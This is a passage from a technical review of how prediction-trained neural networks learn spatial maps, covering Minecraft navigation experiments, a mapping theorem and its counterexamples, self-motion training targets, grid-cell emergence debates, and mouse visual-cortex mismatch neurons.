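The landscape measures 40 by 65 units. It has a cave that serves as a landmark, a forest where many views look alike, and a river that the agent can cross only by a bridge. The agent walked between random points, using a standard search method to find the most direct route, and collected 82,630 training samples.

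The network's encoder is a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, and its decoder mirrors the encoder. An attention layer between them is trained to give more weight to the relevant recent pictures, and its output is the latent state. After 200 passes through the data, the mean squared error between predicted and real pictures was 0.094.

Gornet and Thomson then trained a second, smaller network to estimate the agent's position from the latent states, using the true coordinates as its target. Its estimates were off by 5.04 units on average, and more than 80% of the errors were below 7.3 units. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 units to the true position produces errors of about the same size. Always guessing the middle of the landscape would be off by about 20 units on average if the agent were equally likely to be anywhere.

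The control was an autoencoder, a network of similar design that receives one picture and reproduces it. An autoencoder should group places that look alike, such as the two stretches of forest on either side of a lake. Its pictures were more accurate than the predictive network's, as expected, since copying is easier than forecasting. But its latent states were worse for finding position, with 80% of estimates falling within 13.1 units of the true location.

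For pairs of moments within 100 steps of each other on the same walk, the distance between latent states grew roughly with the logarithm of the real distance (correlation 0.827). On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 units apart to 4 adds as much as going from 20 to 40, so the representation is most detailed at short range. The latent distance gave 0.627 bits of information about the real distance, compared with 0.227 bits for the autoencoder and 0.911 bits for the true positions with 2 units of noise. One bit would be enough to tell whether a distance falls in the nearer or the farther half.

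Each pair comes from a single walk, so the distance measure tests only local geometry, not whether two walks that cross at the bridge produce similar states there. The position reader tests that better because it has to output the same coordinates whichever route the agent took.

### Two identical red rooms

The ring of rooms tests how each network handles perceptual aliasing. The autoencoder placed pictures from one red room in the other, while the predictive network kept the two rooms apart.

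| Measure | Predictive network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Picture error in the landscape | 0.094 (next picture) | 0.039 (same picture) |
| 80% of position errors in the landscape fall below | 7.3 units | 13.1 units |
| Distance information in the landscape | 0.627 bits | 0.227 bits |
| Mean position error in the ring | 0.071 units | 5.004 units |
| Correlation of latent and real distance in the ring | 0.827 | 0.288 |

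Gornet and Thomson conclude that prediction is necessary to map such an environment, and support this with a short theorem. If two places produce the same picture, any function from a single picture to a place gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. The theorem is correct, but it only rules out methods that use one picture at a time, and a method can use several pictures without predicting. A network that reproduced its last ten pictures would have the same clues about which red room it was in as one that used them to predict the eleventh.

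Unlike the predictive network, the autoencoder neither forecasts nor remembers, and the supplementary tests suggest that memory matters a great deal. When the predictive network had only one past picture, its position errors were high in many parts of the landscape, although it was still forecasting. Forecasting from a single picture is therefore not enough. Errors fell with five past pictures and reached 7.3 with ten. States taken from the encoder, before the attention layer had combined the pictures, were about as poor as the autoencoder's. The tests do not show whether forecasting adds anything once the ten pictures are available. Testing this would require a network that receives the same ten pictures but learns a different task, or learns nothing.

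At 20 a second, ten pictures also span only half a second of walking, which is enough to reveal depth but seldom enough to include the last landmark. With the same window, the network in the ring could tell the red rooms apart only when the window also held something from outside them. In two other supplementary results, position errors moved toward the autoencoder's when the agent turned at random speeds as it walked, and when it took two pictures a second instead of 20. Both results fit a network that relies on small, regular changes between pictures.

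### Place-like units

Gornet and Thomson next looked at 128 individual units in the latent state, counting each as active wherever its value was in its own top 10%. The active spots clustered in patches, like the firing of a place cell. The average patch covered 254.6 square units, or 9.8% of the landscape. Patch size depends on the 10% cut-off, so the clustering itself is more informative. Every block of the landscape had at least one active unit, and 87.6% of blocks had a unique combination of active units. When Gornet and Thomson removed the trees and scattered new ones, the patches stayed largely where they were. The overlap between a unit's old and new patches was about 83% of the area covered by either.

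The patches also contain information about direction. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the on/off patterns of the 128 units at two places. Gornet and Thomson fitted a linear formula that turns the difference between the patterns into the displacement between the places:

$$s_1 - s_2 \approx W(c_1 - c_2) + b$$

The formula's direction was wrong by 30.6 degrees on average and its distance by 7.89 units. An agent that walked 30 units on a heading 30.6 degrees off would finish about 16 units from its goal, so the formula gives only a rough direction. That direction is also a straight line to the goal, even if the river is in the way, so the agent still needs to know where the bridge is.

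Gornet and Thomson interpret the patches cautiously, noting that simpler networks often develop place-like units and that the behaviour could be an artefact of simplified inputs. It may also depend on the architecture. They observed the patches in a version of the network with wide middle layers, and a version with narrow middle layers predicted pictures about equally well.

### A theorem about perfect prediction

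Experiments like these show that a network can learn a map from pictures. Gornet's thesis asks when a perfect predictor has to. Treat the world as a set of places joined by possible steps, and give each place a view. A walk of $N$ places then produces a sequence of $N$ views. Now compare two worlds, the real one and the one inside the model. Gornet's mapping theorem states that if the two produce exactly the same set of sequences, they have the same places and the same connections, provided that both meet three conditions:

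- **Complete coverage.** Valid walks pass through every place and use every connection.
- **Local unambiguity.** No two valid walks start from different places with the same view, and no two steps from the same place lead to places with the same view.
- **Distinguishability.** No two places have the same set of possible future view sequences.

Under local unambiguity, the first view determines the starting place and each later view determines the next step, so each sequence of views belongs to exactly one walk in each world. The proof pairs walks across the two worlds that have the same views, then pairs the places they reach at the same step. Many walks pass through the same place, and distinguishability is supposed to ensure that it gets the same partner from all of them, because only one place in the other world has the same futures. Connections carry over because paired walks take matching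 steps.

Gornet links this to the theory of automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads symbols, in this case views, one at a time and changes state after each one. The Myhill–Nerode theorem treats two histories as equivalent if exactly the same sequences can follow them. It implies that the smallest automaton for a given set of sequences is unique, apart from the names of its states. Gornet argues that a world that meets the conditions is this smallest automaton, so a perfect predictor must reproduce its structure.

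In the thesis's example of a failed condition, the views on a flat grid repeat every $w$ steps to the east. Two places $w$ steps apart then have identical futures, so the most compact model merges them and represents the grid as a cylinder. Similarly, an endless office hallway with identical doors every ten metres would produce the same pictures as a circular hallway ten metres around. A predictor could get every picture right without learning the building's true shape. If every place looked the same, a model with a single place would predict perfectly.

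If an agent can start a valid walk anywhere, local unambiguity forbids any two places from sharing a view, although Gornet writes that they may share one as long as whole sequences are unique. Each view then identifies its place, and the map is a list of which views follow which, which leaves the theorem little to prove. The ring with two red rooms breaks the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover that experiment, even though it is the best illustration of the theorem.

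One fix is to count only walks that start at a known place, such as the charging dock. This allows the two red rooms, but there is still a counterexample because all the walks have the same length. A robot that starts in room A and goes around a one-way ring of three rooms, A, B and C, can record the seven views A, B, C, A, B, C, A. A one-way straight corridor of seven rooms with those views produces the same record. Both worlds meet all three conditions, although one has three rooms and the other has seven. No two rooms in the corridor have the same future, because each has a different number of views still to come. The proof fails where it pairs up places, because the robot visits room A of the ring three times and each visit matches a different room in the corridor.

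Allowing walks of every length fixes this, because the straight corridor eventually ends and the ring doesn't. With a known start and no limit on length, the automaton argument works even when rooms are identical. The result still applies only to the smallest model. A network that also counted its laps around the ring would make the same predictions with many more states. The theorem excludes such a network by requiring the states of both the model and the world to be distinguishable, but the training objective doesn't enforce this.

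Gornet also proves a version for continuous spaces, which has a similar gap. The theorem states that two worlds with the same views have the same shape if the same loops of views bring the agent back to its starting place in both. An endless spiral ramp on which every level looks the same can have the same views as a flat ring. One turn brings the agent back to its starting place on the ring but leaves it one level higher on the ramp, so the condition fails for this pair. An agent that sees only views can't tell the two apart, because both produce exactly the same sequences. Matching every prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the theorem's condition holds.

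No trained network predicts perfectly, and the theorem, which assumes identical sets of sequences, puts no limit on how wrong the map can be when the predictions are slightly off. Suppose the agent walks clockwise around the five rooms and takes 20 pictures in each, and a model has merged the two red rooms into one. Its predictions are wrong only when the agent leaves a red room, because the next room could be green or blue. If those are coded 0 and 1, the best guess has a squared error of 0.25, as at the T-junction, on two pictures out of 100. The average error is 0.005, even though the map has four rooms instead of five.

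Something similar has happened in a larger system. *From Sensory Input to Cognitive Maps* (von Ebers, 2024) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on transformers trained on turn-by-turn records of Manhattan taxi rides. They predicted the next turn almost perfectly and their states encoded the current location, but the street map the researchers recovered from them differed substantially from the real one, and the transformers struggled when the environment changed. Such errors would matter for the planning and exploration methods that Gornet builds on the mapping theorem, because those methods depend on the recovered connections being right.

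### Predicting the body alone

Another version of Gornet's theorem handles repeated views better. It allows single observations to repeat, as long as no two states produce the same stream of observations over all time. However, it applies only to systems that evolve by a fixed rule, so the agent makes no choices, as with a robot on a fixed patrol or a body in a steady gait.

As a counterpart to the Minecraft experiment, Gornet tested the idea on a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to walk, run and jump. The network resembles the Minecraft one, with simpler layers in place of the image layers. It receives the angles and speeds of the robot's joints and predicts their next values. It receives no camera images and no information about the robot's position or orientation in the room.

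Gornet plotted the latent states along the two directions in which they varied most. Walking, running and jumping occupied separate regions, and the repeated movements of each gait traced loops. Gornet reports that the body's forward motion and the angle of its torso lined up with the main directions of the plot.

This evidence is much weaker than the Minecraft study's. It rests on inspecting the plots, without measurements of prediction or decoding error or a comparison with another network. The joint angles probably already have much of the same structure, because legs repeat a cycle with every stride and running uses different angles from walking. A plot of the raw data would show how much the network had added. Any map the network learned is also of postures rather than places, because a stride produces the same joint signals at either end of a room.

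### Position without prediction

A more general objection is that a successful position reader shows only that the latent states contain enough information to work out the position, and many networks may meet that standard. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested networks that had never learned anything about space. Some had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and others had random weights. The researchers showed the networks views from a 17 by 17 grid of positions in a virtual laboratory and fitted linear formulas to the networks' activity. At positions not used in the fitting, the formulas recovered position, heading and distance to the nearest wall far better than chance, even when only 30% of the positions had been used to fit them.

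Many units in these networks also passed the tests that neuroscientists use to identify place cells, head-direction cells and border cells. When Luo and colleagues removed the units with the strongest spatial patterns and refitted the formulas, the accuracy fell no more than when they removed the same number of units at random. They conclude that such cells may arise in any sufficiently complex system and may have no special role in it.

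The eLife reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* thought that conclusion went too far for the brain. One pointed out that the virtual room was small and had distinctive features on its walls that could reveal the position. Spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where a network that only processes images would have no useful input. Another reviewer called linear decoding from many units a weak test and asked for networks that navigate. The researchers replied that they were offering a null model, a baseline for testing claims about spatial cells, and not a model of the brain. Von Ebers later found that most units in one of their networks failed stricter criteria for spatial cells, and also corrected a mistake in their code for identifying direction cells.

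The argument for a baseline also applies to Gornet and Thomson's network, and their autoencoder answers part of it. The autoencoder shows how much information about position a similar network can extract from single pictures of the same landscape. The predictive network did considerably better, so its map is more than a by-product of image processing. But the autoencoder has no memory, so it can't show how well an untrained network would do with the same ten pictures. It also can't show that the predictive network uses position to make its predictions.

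Von Ebers tried to answer that last question by rebuilding the network from the original code. This also revealed a weakness in the headline result. Gornet and Thomson's position reader had trained on every location in the test, always facing the same way, so the 5.04 units partly measure recall of familiar views. Von Ebers used 50 headings per location and kept a fifth of the location-heading combinations out of training. The network's position estimates remained accurate under this stricter test, though most of the test locations had still appeared in training at other headings.

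Next, von Ebers made the agent's walks more erratic. If the network tracks position by updating it at each step, irregular steps should make its map worse. Predictions of the next picture did become less accurate, but position was about as easy to decode as before. Gornet and Thomson had found the opposite when their agent turned at random, and von Ebers suggests that more even coverage of the landscape, more data or the stricter test may explain the difference. Von Ebers takes the new result as a sign that the attention layer transforms features of recent pictures and doesn't move a position along a map. But a good map might also survive erratic walking, as von Ebers acknowledges, so the inference is not secure.

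A steering test provides stronger evidence. Von Ebers gave the network the agent's speed and turning rate as extra inputs, which improved both its pictures and the accuracy of the decoded position. The test then combined pictures taken at almost the same spot with a constant forward speed. If the network used speed to update its position, the decoded position should have moved forward, but it didn't move as expected at any speed. Because the inputs conflicted, the network may have relied on the pictures, which contain far more detail. Von Ebers also examined the first prediction in each sequence, where earlier pictures had less chance to outweigh the speed, and found no effect there either. Another way of supplying the speed might still work.

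Von Ebers also repeated the removal experiment on the predictive network. Removing the most place-like units harmed position decoding no more than removing random ones, which fits Gornet and Thomson's caution about their patches. But von Ebers tested this only in a small room, 24 units square, where many network units carry overlapping information about position, so losing any one group does little harm. The place-like units might matter more in the full Minecraft landscape, with its lookalike trees and single bridge, but von Ebers leaves that test to future work.

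## What a self-motion term adds to the map

Von Ebers found no sign that a network given velocity as an extra input uses it to track position. In *Self-motion as a structural prior*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead use movement as a training target. Their network still takes in only pictures, but during training it must also output how far the agent has moved. A separate module that receives the agent's velocity supplies the target.

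### A second target, computed from velocity

The picture-predicting part has the same design as Gornet and Thomson's network and processes ten pictures at a time. Two small networks, called output heads, take its latent state as input. The image head produces the next picture, and the position head produces 3,600 numbers, one for each unit of an artificial place-cell code. Each unit responds most strongly when the agent is at that unit's own spot in a square arena, so the pattern across the units gives a position.

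The target for the position head comes from a path-integration module, a recurrent network with 256 hidden units that receives the velocity at each step and outputs a pattern in the same code. Yu and colleagues first trained this module on simulated random walks by a rodent, with the true positions as targets, then froze its weights. The module starts every sequence at position (0, 0), wherever the agent really is. Its output therefore encodes the displacement since the sequence began, and two walks of the same shape in different rooms produce the same target.

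The training loss adds the two errors:

$$L = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}_t, x_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}_t \,\|\, p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, p) = \sum_i \hat{p}_i \log \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the picture. In the second, $p_t$ is the module's pattern, $\hat{p}_t$ is the position head's pattern, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The main results use a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2.

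In a corridor with three place units, a module output of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) puts the agent in the middle. If the position head outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it puts the agent one spot too far along, and the divergence between the two outputs is about 1.08. Multiplied by 0.2, that adds 0.22 to the loss, several times the picture error of 0.04 to 0.07 in one of the test worlds. A position head output of (0.15, 0.75, 0.1) adds only 0.0025. In this example, the position term is larger than the picture error until the head is roughly right, after which the picture error is larger.

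After training, the agent runs on pictures alone, without the velocity module. The researchers read its map from the latent state.

### Three worlds in Minecraft

Yu and colleagues compared networks with and without the position term in three simulated worlds. The first is the pair of look-alike rooms that partly overlap. The second is an indoor space with glass windows and a glass ceiling, where the light changes with the time of day and the weather, and a minecart moves around. The third is Gornet and Thomson's landscape of forest, cave and river.

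They measured local structure by counting how many of a point's nearest neighbours in the original space remain its neighbours in the latent space, beyond the overlap expected by chance. They measured position with a separately trained position reader, as Gornet and Thomson did. They also tried two simpler ways of using movement: giving the network the velocity as an input, and computing the position target with an ordinary recurrent module instead of their own design. All changes in the table are relative to the network without movement information.

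| World | Picture error, velocity input | Picture error, ordinary module | Picture error, their module | Neighbour overlap, their module | Position error, their module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike rooms | −43.0% | −42.1% | −41.8% | +6.9% | −14.1% |
| Changing indoor light | −14.4% | −13.9% | −14.0% | +32.3% | −5.1% |
| Forest, cave and river | −12.7% | −14.1% | −14.7% | +31.5% | −16.0% |

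The choice of method hardly affects picture prediction. Velocity as an input helps for the same reason that knowing the turn helped at the T-junction. The position term helps as much, which is more surprising because the network that uses it never receives the velocity. This is probably because ten successive pictures already show how the agent is moving, and the position term pushes the network to keep that information in its latent state.

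The methods differ more in the geometry of the map. Velocity input improved neighbour overlap a little, the ordinary module improved it more, and the special module improved it most. Velocity input and the ordinary module each increased position error in some worlds, while the special module reduced it in all three.

In the special module, modelled on CA3, a unit stays silent until its internal potential passes a learned threshold, then emits a spike whose size varies with the potential. On the rodent walks, the special module had 19.1% less error than the ordinary module when both had 256 units and 3,600 place units, and 90.0% less with only 128 units. But when Yu and colleagues ran the 256-unit versions on movements from the three worlds without further training, both were accurate and the special module was only slightly better. Such a small difference in the targets is a weak explanation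 for why one module improved position everywhere and the other did not.

Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The supplementary results for the look-alike rooms show how sensitive the position gain is:

| Position term | Picture error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0661 | 0.0497 |
| KL, weight 0.1 | 0.0376 | 0.0453 |
| KL, weight 0.2 | 0.0385 | 0.0427 |
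| KL, weight 0.3 | 0.0385 | 0.0480 |
| Squared error instead of KL | 0.0373 | 0.0512 |

Every version reduces the picture error by about the same amount. The position error falls by 14.1% at the weight used for the main results, falls by 3.4% at a weight of 0.3, and rises by 3.0% with squared error. Each figure is an average over the last passes of training, which smooths fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not depend on a particular loss, but their results support this only for the picture error.

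The self-motion target also cannot resolve perceptual aliasing on its own, because it contains only displacement and is identical for the same walk in either of the look-alike rooms. It can make distances inside each room more accurate, but the agent has to identify the room from a doorway or a coloured flag in the ten pictures.

### Ten trials on a robot

Yu and colleagues also steered a four-legged robot by remote control along a curved indoor path, past a bridge, a pond, gravel piles and plants. They trained two networks on the recordings, one with the position term and one without it. The gap in image error between the two was smaller than in simulation, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the path having few places that look alike.

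They then tested whether the robot could find the nearest of four landmarks. For each landmark they stored the latent states from the training run. The robot compared its current latent state with the stored ones, took the closest match as the nearest landmark, and followed a prepared list of waypoints to it. The robot chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials using the network with the position term and in 4 of 10 using the other network. In every failure, it chose the second-nearest landmark.

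Ten trials per network are not many. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the two networks were equally good. There were 13 successes in 20 trials, and the chance that 9 or more of them would fall to one particular network is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{4} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{13}} = \frac{2{,}100 + 120}{77{,}520} \approx 0.029$$

Counting equally large gaps in either direction doubles this probability to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more failure by the network with the self-motion term would have raised it to 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 55% to nearly 100% with the term and about 12% to 74% without it. If both networks had kept their observed success rates over 20 trials each, the test would have given a probability of about 0.002.

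More trials would not remove all the uncertainty, because the experiment compared only two trained networks, and even networks trained in the same way can differ. The task was also narrower than navigation, since the robot had to recognise where it was but did not have to plan a route. The result is therefore evidence for more stable place recognition.

### Whether the target counts as supervision

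Yu and colleagues describe the position term as a structural prior that constrains how the latent state can evolve, rather than an explicit supervision signal or an ordinary regulariser. The loss does not fit this description well, because it penalises an output for its distance from a target that comes from elsewhere, as supervised learning does. It closely resembles distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of another that is already trained. It also does not forbid any latent state. Because the term has a finite weight, training can leave the position wrong if that improves the network's pictures enough.

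The self-motion term required no position labels in the three worlds, because it uses only velocity, which most robots already measure. The module did need position labels earlier, when it learned to add up velocities on simulated walks. It needs them only once, because adding up velocities works the same way in any building.

Yu and colleagues also argue that the benefit is greater than any additional training signal would give. A direct test would be to keep the position term but pair each sequence with the displacement from another. If the map still improved, the improvement would be due to the extra task rather than the movement information.

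Fang and colleagues train their path integrator on the agent's true position and heading, although they report that it develops grid-like units "without any explicit spatial supervision". The training loss compares the network's output with the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells at the agent's true final pose, and that activity encodes position and heading. The vision module is supervised too. It turns the camera image into an overhead map, and its loss compares that map with the true one.

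The position estimate is useful. When Fang and colleagues disabled the path integrator, the estimated trajectories became less accurate and the overhead maps were fragmented and distorted. They take this as evidence that the grid-like code is necessary, but disabling the module removes the position estimate along with the grid pattern. The test therefore shows that mapping needs an estimate of the camera's position, but not that it needs a hexagonal code.

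Their system also applies the idea to other agents. A second network receives the velocities of the agent and a partner, and learns to predict both positions and the distance between them. Some of its units came to respond to the partner's location. Removing 20 units tuned to distance harmed the distance estimates more than removing 20 at random. The agents use these estimates when they explore a maze together and exchange compressed messages. Cutting the message limit from 128 to 4 bits per step lowered their success rate from 73.5% to 64.4%, and that of agents that broadcast everything from 67.6% to 28.6%.

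### Movement built into the network

An architecture can make a network account for movement, which a loss term only encourages. An early example is the Tolman–Eichenbaum Machine (Whittington and colleagues, 2019), a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. It is a recurrent network with a different weight matrix for each action. The matrix for "step north" updates the internal position, which the model then uses to look up past observations from that place. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2026) point out in *MapFormer* that this is slow to train because the matrices have to be multiplied one after another, and that the designer has to know the set of actions in advance.

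MapFormer does the same job inside a transformer. Transformers need a way to mark the order of the items in their input. A common method, rotary encoding, rotates the vectors for each item by an angle that grows steadily along the sequence, so the tenth item is turned ten times as far as the first. In MapFormer, the rotation is a running total, to which each item adds its own angle. Suppose a step east adds 10 degrees to one angle and a step north adds 10 degrees to another, with west and south subtracting the same amounts. The walk east, east, north, west, west leaves the eastward angle at 0 and the northward angle at 10. This is the same code the agent would have after a single step north. Thirty-six steps east would also bring the eastward angle back to 0, so larger grids need smaller angles. The sums for a whole sequence can be computed quickly and all at once.

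The test is a walk on a grid with objects placed at random. The model receives a sequence of symbols that alternates between moves and objects, without being told which are which. Whenever the walk returns to a square, the model has to predict the object there. Because the objects are random, it can only do this by recognising that the walk has returned to that square.

On grids of the size used in training, a transformer with ordinary rotary encoding scored 33%, and the best rival design reached 67% with four layers. Single-layer versions of MapFormer scored 99% to 100%. A version that matched items by content alone scored 16%. With walks twice as long on grids twice as wide, MapFormer still scored 96% to 99%, and no rival scored above 59%. Rambaud and colleagues also found that objects added almost nothing to the learned angles, while opposite moves added opposite amounts. Accuracy peaked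 as soon as the model had learned to separate moves from objects in this way.

This is the clearest evidence in the section that movement can do something pictures cannot, but the task is far from a robot's. The inputs are symbols, and every move succeeds exactly. The angles also add up to the same total in any order. That suits moves like north and east, but a robot told to go forward one metre and turn left ends up in a different place if it turns first. Rambaud and colleagues describe how to extend the method to movements whose order matters, though this makes it slower.

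*Vector Quantization in the Brain* (Peng, Dong and Wu, 2025) applies a still stricter rule to images. Its latent codes are bumps of activity on a fixed grid that wraps around at its edges, and the designers decide in advance which way each action shifts the bump. If there are ten codes along one axis and the agent moves right three times, the only latent paths allowed are 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-5 and so on, one for each starting point. The model picks the path closest to its image encoder's output, so the images determine where the path starts and the actions determine the rest. Over long sequences, including Google Street View scenes, the model predicted images better than designs that compress each image first and model time separately. The drawback is that when the body doesn't move as commanded, for example because a robot's foot slips, the latent path still follows the command, whereas a network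 trained with a soft loss can follow the image instead.

### Camera pose as a query

Before these designs, Ramakrishnan, Nagarajan and colleagues used self-motion to specify which view to predict (*Environment predictive coding for embodied agents*, 2021). They recorded video walkthroughs of 332 scanned buildings and split each video into zones, groups of frames that show much the same part of the building. They hid some zones and gave the model the pictures and camera poses from the rest, plus one camera pose from a hidden zone. The model had to predict the visual features seen from that pose. Hiding single frames would have made the task trivial, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene.

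The contrastive loss is low when a prediction is closer to the features of the correct zone than to those of other zones. Some of those other zones come from the same video, so recognising the building's general style is not enough. For example, a model that has seen a dining room and receives a pose just beyond the room's far wall can lower its loss by predicting a kitchen.

Agents initialized with the trained encoder then learned to explore unfamiliar buildings. In 1,000 steps in large scanned buildings, they covered 172.4 square metres on average, compared with 155.6 for agents with the same image features but no such pretraining, and 141.2 for agents pretrained on the same videos without camera poses. They also found more objects, 36.4 compared with 26.8 and 26.0 respectively. Video pretraining without poses therefore gave no improvement on either measure.

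That comparison changes more than the poses, because the version without them predicted the next 15 frames from the previous 25, while the main model filled in hidden zones from the whole walk. Part of the gain may come from this longer time span. The poses do not need to be precise. When the researchers added realistic noise to the depth and pose data in the videos, the agents covered slightly more ground (181.0 square metres) and found slightly fewer objects (33.8).

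### Grid-like units in trained networks

Yu et al. and Fang et al. present hexagonal firing patterns as a sign that their path integrators resemble the brain's. Researchers have disputed for years whether learning to integrate movement produces such patterns.

Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in one module share the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why this suits path integration. In a one-dimensional version, a module of ten units covers a corridor, and unit 3 is active at positions 3, 13, 23 and so on. From any of those positions, one step forward moves the activity from unit 3 to unit 4. If each unit instead fired at a random set of positions, the network would have to learn the next unit separately for every combination of active units. With a second module of nine units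 that repeats every nine steps, the pair of active units is different at each of 90 positions, so 19 units can distinguish as many positions as 90 place cells.

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like patterns in networks that had learned to track position from velocity. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found units with grid and band patterns, though the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues found roughly hexagonal grids in a larger navigating agent. According to Dorrell and Whittington, later critics argued that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

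In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration to test how often grids appear. They varied the architecture, activation function, training method and format of the position target. They counted a network as a path integrator if its error was below 10 centimetres in a 2.2-metre-wide arena, and as possibly grid-like if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed grids.

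Whether the networks formed grids depended on the format of their training targets. Grids did not form when the targets were coordinates or simple bell-shaped place cells. They appeared when each place cell had an inhibitory ring of a particular form around its centre, but cells in the hippocampus do not have this ring. When the artificial place cells varied in size and had several firing spots each, as in real animals, the networks still tracked position but no longer formed grids.

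The ring gives the target a preferred scale. A bell curve contains long and short spatial ripples, with the longest ones strongest. Subtracting a wider bell curve of the same total size cancels the longest ripples, so ripples of intermediate length become the strongest. For widths of 6 and 12 centimetres, the strongest ripple is about 39 centimetres long, and doubling both widths doubles that length. The programmer's choice of width therefore largely fixes the spacing of the grids, as Schaeffer and colleagues observed in their networks. They concluded that researchers had built grids into the targets without saying so, and that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these models without already knowing that such cells exist.

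*Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) argued that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) addressed the complaint about added ingredients by placing a normalisation step inside the recurrent network, so that equal steps in space produce equal changes in its activity. Hexagonal patterns then appear without an extra loss term. The normalisation is still a design choice, but a more general one than the choice of place cell shape.

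These results bear on both path integrators. Yu and colleagues give their place cells the inhibitory ring, with widths of 0.06 and 0.12, and then rescale them so that every value is non-negative. They found hexagonal patterns only in versions with learnable thresholds, while the ordinary module produced square ones. The thresholds may well matter, but the comparison used the type of target most likely to produce grids. Fang and colleagues use bell-shaped place cells without a ring, and support their result with a mathematical argument that hexagonal codes are the most efficient way to represent steps in two dimensions. Their main measure is a gridness score, which Schaeffer and colleagues found can be high for a unit with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern.

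Dorrell and Whittington's review gives path integration a more specific role, which is to align the grid patterns. Models that only have to encode position efficiently tend to produce place cells. Some produce hexagonal patterns, but the orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which does not happen in animals. Adding path integration aligns the patterns because the same step then has to change the code in the same way everywhere. Grids also need other ingredients, chiefly activity that is low and never negative. To get several modules with different spacings, a model needs a measure of accuracy that stops rewarding it for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in, one of them their own. The review regards path integration as essential, but Schaeffer's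 finding that it is not enough alone still holds.

Standard recurrent networks that develop grids still differ from the brain in how much they rely on those grids to track position. When researchers removed the grid units, the networks could still track their position using units with striped patterns, each of which follows movement along one direction. The grids build on these striped units. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration.

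## Evidence from animals that movement shapes sensory prediction

Trained networks show what a prediction objective can produce, but recordings from animals are needed to show whether a brain compares what it senses with what its own movements should cause. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt inferred such a comparison from flies that kept circling. Neuroscientists now look for it by recording single neurons while a mouse controls a virtual world and then briefly loses that control.

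### Stopping the scene while a mouse runs

Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener introduced the test in *Sensorimotor mismatch signals in primary visual cortex of the behaving mouse* (2012). A mouse ran on a ball with its head held still, and a curved screen around it showed a tunnel. In the closed-loop condition, the ball's rotation set the speed at which the tunnel walls moved past, but the computer occasionally froze the walls for one second while the mouse kept running. In the open-loop condition, the screen replayed the wall movement from an earlier run, regardless of what the mouse was doing. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) became much more active when the walls froze. According to the review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, their activity grew in proportion to how much slower the walls moved than the mouse's running predicted.

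A subtraction would produce this pattern. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex fire rarely at rest, so they have little room to signal a negative error by firing less. The theory therefore assigns the two directions of error to two kinds of neuron, as Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, explain. If $P$ is the predicted flow speed and $T$ the actual one, then

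$$E^- = \max(0,\, P - T), \qquad E^+ = \max(0,\, T - P)$$

When a mouse runs at 20 centimetres a second and the walls move past at the same speed, the errors $E^-$ and $E^+$ are both zero. If the walls stop, $E^-$ jumps to 20, or to 10 if the mouse was running at half that speed. If the mouse stands still and the walls start to move, $E^+$ rises instead.

Keller and colleagues called a neuron a mismatch neuron if its activity rose when the visual flow stopped and the rise was at least twice as large during running. Muzzu and Saleem (2021) report in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* that the share of neurons meeting this test has ranged from 5% to 39% across studies.

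The responses also depend on how the animals were raised. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes mice raised in virtual reality, where running controlled the visual flow for one group but not for the other. The two groups' excitatory neurons responded very differently when the flow stopped during running. The study also suggests a mechanism in which moving scenes activate a class of inhibitory neurons that suppress the mismatch neurons, so stopping the flow removes the inhibition while the excitation from running continues.

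### A movement signal in visual cortex

If V1 subtracts predicted flow, it needs a source for that prediction. A 2017 study led by Marcus Leinweber, included in Attinger's thesis, looked for one by tracing the inputs to V1 with a modified rabies virus, which passes from a neuron to the cells that feed into it. Among movement-related areas, the largest input came from a region spanning parts of the anterior cingulate cortex and the secondary motor cortex. This region contained about 1,750 labelled cells per mouse, roughly twice as many as the thalamic nucleus that relays signals from the eyes.

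They then recorded from 6,007 of the region's nerve fibres inside V1 while ten mice ran. The fibres' average activity began to rise about 0.9 seconds before a mouse started running, because about 30% of them became active before the run began. The average fibre became active 0.28 seconds after the run began, earlier than V1's own upper-layer neurons, which became active at 0.43 seconds. The fibres did not react when the walls froze, which fits the idea that they carry a prediction that depends on running and not on the error.

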